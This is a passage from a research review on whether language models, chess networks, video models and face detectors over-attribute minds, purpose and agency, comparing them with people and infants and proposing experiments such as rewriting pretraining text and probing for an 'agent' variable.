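The altered models also became slightly worse at distinguishing things with minds from things without them. People rated animals 3.89 points higher than natural things, while the tuned models rated them 1.78 points higher and the altered models 1.26. In signal detection terms, safety training seems to raise the threshold for attributing a mind without teaching models to make the distinction as people do.

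A general tendency to give higher ratings doesn't fully explain the rise, because ratings of humans rose much less than the others, and their increase wasn't statistically reliable in the July data. Accuracy on questions about what characters in stories know or want didn't change reliably either. These models' ability to work out what a person thinks therefore appears largely separate from their tendency to attribute intentions to things such as the wind.

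The July study's other manipulation is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues shifted the tuned models' activations toward those associated with affirming their own consciousness. The average rating rose to 6.99 for natural things and 7.11 for humans, so the models attributed about as much mind to wind and mountains as to people. Their answers to survey questions about religion, values and happiness did move closer to those of Americans. But models that rate nearly everything at about 7 may just be agreeing with the question. A simple control would be to ask them to rate a plainly false claim, such as that a mountain has wheels.

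The closest these studies come to testing designer inference is a question about belief in God, which is very different from concluding that someone arranged a particular pattern. The results are also unstable. In the March study, undoing the safety training raised belief by 2.94 points out of 10 when the models reasoned first, but by only 0.43 when they answered directly. Gemma 2 9B contributed nothing to the 2.94-point rise because its answers didn't change.

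Gemma 2 2B and 9B also appear in the Knobe study. Tuning as a whole made Gemma 2 9B much more likely to say that a person had caused something intentionally, but its safety training, which is one part of tuning, made it less likely to see a mind in the wind. Post-training is therefore unlikely to have one overall effect on how readily models see agency. Judging what a person intended is a different task from judging whether a thing can have intentions at all, and developers have an obvious reason to train models to be cautious about the second.

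If safety training holds these ratings down, something earlier in training must have put them higher. That could be pretraining, but it could also be the rest of post-training, because the altered models still had their instruction tuning. Kim and colleagues didn't give the base models the questionnaire, but they did compare activations in the base and tuned versions of Llama. They found that tuning made the activation pattern for attributing minds slightly more opposed to the pattern for refusing harmful requests. The average angle between the two patterns rose from 100 degrees to 110, where 90 would mean they were unrelated. This fits their account, but it doesn't show how much of a mind the base model would attribute to a mountain. Kim and colleagues had no access to the base versions of the two Gemma models, but Raimondi and colleagues tested both, so another group could give them the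 questionnaire.

### Changing the pretraining text

To find out whether human writing causes the bias, researchers would have to filter or rewrite the pretraining text and then measure how readily the resulting model sees purpose or agency. We found no experiment that did this. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different collections of text but dismissed the idea as too expensive to be realistic. That is a fair objection for models with billions of parameters, but much smaller models would be enough, provided that the model trained on unchanged text shows the bias.

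The rewriting could follow *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which edited texts about AI for human readers. The study counted a description as anthropomorphic if its verb is one we strongly associate with human activity, or if it presents the AI as the agent of the action. It then replaced the verb or restructured the sentence, for instance as "the model is used to perform a task."

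The first kind of edit is easy to apply to descriptions of nature. For example, "the river wants to reach the sea" becomes "the river flows to the sea". The second kind isn't, because saying that a river "is used" implies that it has a user, and therefore a purpose.

Purposes need a rule of their own. The editors should delete the claim that rain falls so that plants can grow, but keep the claim that eyes are for seeing. Otherwise, a model that reported fewer purposes might simply know less about them. The experiment would compare at least four versions of the same collection of text:

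- unchanged
- with unwarranted purposes and intentions rewritten
- with as many neutral sentences rewritten
- with more accidents and aimless motion added

Rewriting the purposes should weaken the bias if models pick it up by imitation, while adding accidents and aimless motion should weaken it if they overextend accurate learning. The neutral rewriting is a control, because any rewriting could change a model's answers by making the prose more uniform. Researchers should train several copies on each version, since Itzhak and colleagues found that chance alone shifts bias scores. They would test the base models by comparing the probabilities of matched sentences, such as "the rock is pointy because layers built up" and "the rock is pointy so that animals won't sit on it", with sentences about true purposes as controls. Then they would tune every copy on the same data and test it again. If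 the four versions differed before tuning but not after it, post-training would have overridden what the models learned from the text. If the bias was absent in all the base models and appeared equally in all the tuned ones, post-training would be the likely source, though a latent bias unrelated to the edited sentences would produce the same results.

The rewriting would be the hard part. Even a few hundred million words are too many to edit by hand, so another language model would have to find the sentences that attribute purpose, and it might miss some because of its own bias. Some sentences would be difficult for anyone to classify, such as one in a novel where a storm "threatens" a village.

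A cheaper experiment would take an existing open base model and continue its pretraining on a smaller amount of edited text, with unwarranted purposes removed for one copy and added for another. If the two copies then explained rocks and clouds differently, that would show that text can change the habit, but not that text created it, because the original model would already have been trained on unedited text.

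## Systems trained without human text

Some networks learn from chess games, animations or video, without any human writing. The simplest argument that these domain-only systems would lack the biases described so far is that they have nothing to imitate. A record of chess moves contains no sentences about purpose.

A system trained without human text could still have a bias toward seeing agency, even though it has no words for purpose. A chess model, for example, can't claim that rocks are pointy to protect themselves. But to predict its data well, a network may compute an internal variable that represents some property of an agent, such as what a player wants or how skilled the player is. It may then apply that variable to data that no agent produced. Whether a system has such variables, and whether it misapplies them, depends on how it was trained.

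In people, the tendency begins before language. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of research on how people see minds in moving shapes, reports that babies a couple of days old prefer to look at shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. This makes it unlikely that the human tendency comes entirely from language. It isn't evidence that a network would show the same preference, because newborns have an evolved visual system and networks don't.

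### A chess model that estimates skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small networks on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks had the same design as language models, but their only input was the written record of each game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and their only task was to predict the next character. Karvonen did not give them the rules of chess or the players' ratings. The larger network still made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time.

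Knowing how good a chess player is makes their moves easier to predict. Karvonen trained a linear probe, like those Wu and Shi used for motives, to read the network's activations and tell players with Elo ratings (a measure of chess skill) below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time. On an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, it was right 69.3 percent of the time, so training accounts for about 21 points of its accuracy.

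To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen calculated the average difference in activations between 2,000 high-skill and 2,000 low-skill games. He then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference while the network played the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. The table gives the larger network's win rate, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
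|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Position after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Only the second row bears on bias. The network played much worse after random moves, and adding the skill direction recovered about half of the loss. Karvonen suggests that the network had continued these games as weak players would. In support, the probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 randomly started games as low-skill. The network seems to have applied a skill estimate it learned from human players to moves that no player chose.

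This reading calls for caution. The probe could only output "high" or "low", so it could not indicate that there was no player. "Skill" is also a human label for a variable that may only track how good the moves have been so far, which helps to predict the next ones whether or not anybody is playing. Karvonen's probes also covered only the board and skill, not goals. A variable for intention would distinguish, for example, a player preparing to attack the king from one trying to exchange queens.

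### Justified guesses about where data come from

Even if the network does represent a weak player, that may be the best available guess. Let q be the share of random games in the training data. After seeing some moves, the odds that nobody chose them are

q/(1 − q) × P(moves | random choice)/P(moves | players)

Suppose that a random generator picks each move with a probability of 1 in 30, and that weak players would make the same moves with a typical probability of 1 in 60. After 20 moves, the generator is 2 to the power of 20, or about a million, times more likely than a weak player to have produced the sequence. If 1 percent of the training games were random, the odds that the moves were random would be about 10,000 to 1. A network that still treated them as a weak player's moves would be biased, because the evidence against that would be overwhelming.

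Karvonen's training data came from human games, so q was close to zero, and no sequence of moves could have raised the odds much. Mixing a known share of random games into the training data would help distinguish a bias from a reasonable guess. If the skill variable still affected the network's predictions for random games, the network would be applying what it had learned about players too broadly. The same distinction applies to a tuned model that labels a task a likely test because nearly every task in its post-training was a test.

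In an earlier experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a similar network on randomly generated games of Othello, a board game. It also learned to keep track of the board, but the games had no players whose skill it could estimate. A chess model trained on random legal games would be a closer comparison with Karvonen's, because the two models would differ only in whether anyone had been trying to win the games in their training data.

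Protein sequences and weather records reflect human thinking less than human chess games do. Mutation and natural selection produced most protein sequences. A network trained on them may well learn a variable for what a protein does, since a protein's function limits which sequences will work. Biologists accept function as a kind of purpose, and it involves no agent. Weather follows physics, so a variable for somebody's intentions would not improve a forecast.

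Protein and weather data still contain traces of people. Some proteins were engineered, and people decide where to put weather stations and when to take readings. A network that learned these patterns would represent its data accurately. It would be biased if it treated a natural protein as engineered or a storm as deliberately caused. No published study seems to have looked for such mistakes, so the models' lack of bias is a prediction, though a well-founded one.

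### Expecting goals from animated shapes

With animations, researchers can decide whether the shapes have goals. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses them to compare networks with infants. In each episode, a simple shape moves around a grid in eight clips, followed by a ninth clip that is either consistent or inconsistent with them. In the preference task, as in Treger and Ullman's videos of animate actors, the shape repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then change places, and the observer should expect the shape to go to the same object in its new position.

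Gandhi and colleagues created 28,000 training episodes and used 80 percent of them to train three networks. Two of the networks predicted the shape's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. None could answer questions, so the researchers measured surprise as the largest prediction error at any step of a clip. A network counts as expecting whichever of two clips gives the smaller error. The table shows how often each network's error was larger for the clip that ought to be surprising. Guessing would give 50 percent.

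| The clip that should be more surprising | Simple movement network | Recurrent movement network | Recurrent video network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape goes to the other object | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| The shape takes a needless detour | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| The detour is by a shape that used to move efficiently, not by one that never did | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |

None of the networks made predictions consistent with the shape preferring a particular object. The simple network predicted that the shape would return to the same place, while the recurrent ones, which process the clips in order, usually predicted that it would go to the nearer object. All three predicted short paths, but the recurrent networks did so almost equally for shapes that had earlier wandered for no reason. Gandhi and colleagues call this overgeneralisation.

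It resembles the overextension of accurate learning, but it needn't involve an agent. A network that learns that shapes usually travel straight to an object has learned a rule about paths, and it would learn a similar rule if it were trained on falling stones.

*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) then tested 11-month-old babies on six of these tasks over video calls. Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In the larger of two experiments, with 58 babies, they looked longer when the shape went to the other object (p = 0.049) and when a previously efficient shape took a detour (p = 0.008). On the other four tasks, their looking times did not differ reliably.

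The difference on the preference task is barely significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the smaller experiment had also found it. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks lack principles that infants have. Overall, a hypothetical model that was never surprised came closer to the infants' looking times than any of the three networks, partly because the infants responded weakly to most of the tasks.

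The wandering shapes are the closest these tests come to aimless motion, and the two papers reach different conclusions about them. Stojnić and colleagues report that the networks expected efficient movement only from shapes that had already moved efficiently, while infants also expected it from wandering shapes. The papers made different comparisons, since the 2021 test compared two kinds of shape taking the same detour and the later test compared two paths taken by the same shape. The claim about infants is also weak, because their looking times for wandering shapes did not differ reliably between the two paths (p = 0.119).

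Neither study can give a proper false-alarm rate, because the simulator gave every shape a goal object. Treger and Ullman, who also tested vision-language models, included inanimate actors when they trained their own small networks. Half of the actors in the training sequences moved by themselves at the start, which marked them as animate, and 320 examples were enough for a network to learn the distinction. But under this definition, anything that moves without a visible push is animate, so a network that learned it perfectly would classify a leaf blowing in the wind as animate.

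A programmer can also build agents and their goals into a model's structure, as in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022). Such a model will treat a drifting shape as purposeful without any training on text, unless the programmer has also allowed for the possibility that the shape has no goal.

### What people add through labels, data and rewards

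A system that has never processed a sentence can still pick up the human habit of seeing purpose and agency from human judgments. For example, Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, asked people whether the two shapes in each of 500 *PHASE* animations were friendly, neutral or adversarial towards each other. The table compares the most common answer for each animation with the goals the simulator had given the shapes.

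| Most common human answer | Friendly goals | Neutral goals | Adversarial goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 114 | 80 | 4 |
| Neutral | 12 | 96 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 3 | 120 | 67 |

People saw a friendly or adversarial relationship in 188 of the 204 animations with social goals, but also in 200 of the 296 with neutral ones. Treated as hits and false alarms, these counts give a d′ of 0.96 and a c of −0.94, which is a strong bias towards seeing a relationship. Some of the false alarms are understandable, because two shapes that each happen to be taking the same ball to the same place look as if they are cooperating. The shapes also had eyes, and the instructions called them "creatures".

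Malik and Isik then trained a network called SocialGNN to predict the most common human answer. For each frame, it received the position, speed, angle and size of every shape and object, with a link between any two that were touching. Its accuracy on new animations was almost as high as the level of agreement between people. An otherwise similar network without the links did worse.

SocialGNN used no text, but it was trained to label a neutral animation friendly whenever most people had done so. Its input marked which items were agents, so it did not have to detect them. Comparing it with a copy trained on the simulator's own labels would show how much of its tendency to report relationships came from the human answers.

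A human-like answer doesn't show that a network represents goals. SocialGNN has no explicit variables for the shapes' goals or beliefs, unlike SIMPLE, which infers goals by simulating paths. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* (Malik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared both models with brain scans of 25 people who watched *PHASE* animations. Each model explained some of the activity that the other did not, both in a region linked with perceiving social interaction and in one linked with reasoning about minds. People may therefore use both methods, and a system that uses only SocialGNN's could reproduce many human judgments without explicitly representing goals.

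Video models trained without captions, such as V-JEPA 2, have had less human help. V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting missing parts of about a million hours of video. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) tested whether such models group social scenes as people do. They collected 49,484 judgments in which someone watched three short clips of two people and picked the odd one out. They used these judgments to estimate how similar people find each pair of clips, then measured how much of the variation in similarity each model could explain. Because people's judgments differ, a model could explain at most about 21 percent of the variation.

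| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, smaller version | 5.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 8.6% |
| Language model given only captions of the clips | 13.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 after training on human judgments | 16.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 after training on human judgments | 17.2% |

Captions written by people contained more of what matters to human viewers than either video model had learned from video alone. Adding a modest number of human judgments more than closed this gap. This supports the claim that, at least for these models, much of the human way of seeing social scenes comes from people's own descriptions and judgments. It provides little evidence about false alarms, since every clip really did show two people.

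The video models' low scores could also be due to poor perception. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) found that 12 numbers, giving the position and direction of two people's heads in three dimensions, predicted human judgments of short clips about as well as 270 numbers describing their whole bodies. Adding the 12 numbers to vision models improved predictions of whether people would say the pair were facing each other for 349 of the 351 models tested. Most of the models therefore lacked simple information about who was looking at whom. The lack of that information could keep a model from recognizing real interactions and also from seeing ones that aren't there.

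Human choices still shape a system trained without captions or ratings. People choose what to film, and they film people and animals far more often than inanimate things. They also choose the rewards. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess only by playing against itself, but its programmers rewarded it for winning. Every position it learned from came from a game between two players trying to win, so a variable for an opponent's aims could be as useful to it as to a network trained on human games from Lichess.

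### Faces in objects

Seeing a face in a power socket is a weaker mistake than seeing a purpose in a cloud, because people who see the face know that nobody is there. But researchers can easily change a face detector's training data and count its false alarms. For *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Hamilton, Stent and colleagues collected 5,000 pictures of objects in which people see faces. They tested two versions of a standard face detector after further training on different kinds of face. The scores are average precision, which is 100 percent for a detector that finds every marked face and reports nothing else.

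| Further training on | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Faces in objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |

The detectors trained on human faces mostly ignored the objects. Training on photographs of animals made both the ResNet50 and MobileNet versions more likely to find faces in objects, although the photographs included no such examples. Hamilton and colleagues say that this closed about half of the gap to a detector trained on the objects themselves, which is true of ResNet50, but the figure for MobileNet was 29 percent.

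This is the best experimental support here for overextension without language. A detector that must accept a wider range of real faces also accepts more false ones. However, detecting faces is very different from attributing purpose, and people had marked the faces in all the training pictures. Annotators also judged only 47 percent of the faces in the collection to be accidental rather than designed, so a system that attributed some of the others to a designer would be right.

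In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) used the same pictures but added controls. They asked six models whether the face in each picture was human, animal, cartoon, alien or none of these, and focused on faces that people do not see as human. They repeated the question after shuffling small tiles of the picture, which destroys the face, and after replacing the picture with its average colour. The results for four of the models show how much these controls matter.

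| "Human" answers | Picture with a face | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only network | 5.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 59.0% | 100% |

The vision-only network gave far fewer "human" answers than LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which were trained on text as well as images. SmolVLM was also trained on text but gave as few as the vision-only network, so training on text does not by itself explain the difference. When the prompt listed only the names of the categories and no longer described them as kinds of face, LLaVA-1.5's rate of "human" answers fell from 59 to 11 percent and Qwen2-VL's from 51 to 9 percent. Under the original wording, Qwen2-VL called every plain patch of colour human, so many of its answers had nothing to do with faces.

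The vision-only network's low rate is hard to interpret too. The network could not read the categories, so Chen and colleagues represented each one by the average of pictures that people had already sorted. Even "none of these" was an average of pictures with faces in them, so the network had no real way to answer that there was no face.

*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) is further evidence that these systems lack the human bias. It studied objects shaped like animals, which people readily see as animal-like, and describes this "animal bias" as a striking difference between the human brain and deep networks. The labels could again be the cause, since rewarding a network for calling a cow-shaped mug a mug may train it to ignore the resemblance to a cow.

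### Measuring attribution without language

Researchers can test a system that cannot answer questions by measuring its prediction error. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) used this method on a V-JEPA video model trained without captions. The model was shown pairs of videos, one of which broke a physical rule, for example by making an object vanish. Its prediction error was usually higher for the impossible video, and even versions trained on one week of video did better than chance.

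The same method could test for false alarms about agents. Researchers would show the model a shape that drifts past an object at a constant speed, then compare two endings, one in which the shape carries on and one in which it turns towards the object:

goal score = error(carries on) − error(turns towards the object)

A positive score means the model predicted that the shape would turn. This would be a hit if the shape had gone to the object several times before, and a false alarm if it had only drifted. The hit and false-alarm rates would then give d′ and c, as they do for answers in words. The researchers would need to check that the model can track the shape at all, and that turning is not just more common in its training videos.

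A probe can look for the agent variable more directly. A version for chess could work as follows:

1. Train a network on human games mixed with a known share of random ones.
2. Train a probe to tell the two apart from the network's activations, so that "no player" is one of the possible answers.
3. Apply it to new games without a player and count how often it reports one.
4. Repeat this on an untrained copy of the network.
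5. Shift the activations along the direction the probe has found, and check whether the network's predicted moves change.

The untrained copy matters because a network has some structure before it learns anything. Karvonen's probe reached 69.3 percent accuracy on an untrained copy, and Chen and colleagues cite work that found face-selective units in untrained vision networks. The last step, which Wu and Shi also applied to motives, guards against attributing the probe's error to the network, since the probe may only have learned to detect blunders.

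The new games in step 3 should include some that are orderly but aimless, such as games in which both sides always play the first legal move in alphabetical order. These would be the chess equivalent of using rings of stones sorted by frost to test designer inference. If the network treated random games as playerless but alphabetical ones as played by someone trying to win, it would be mistaking order for purpose despite having had no training on human text.
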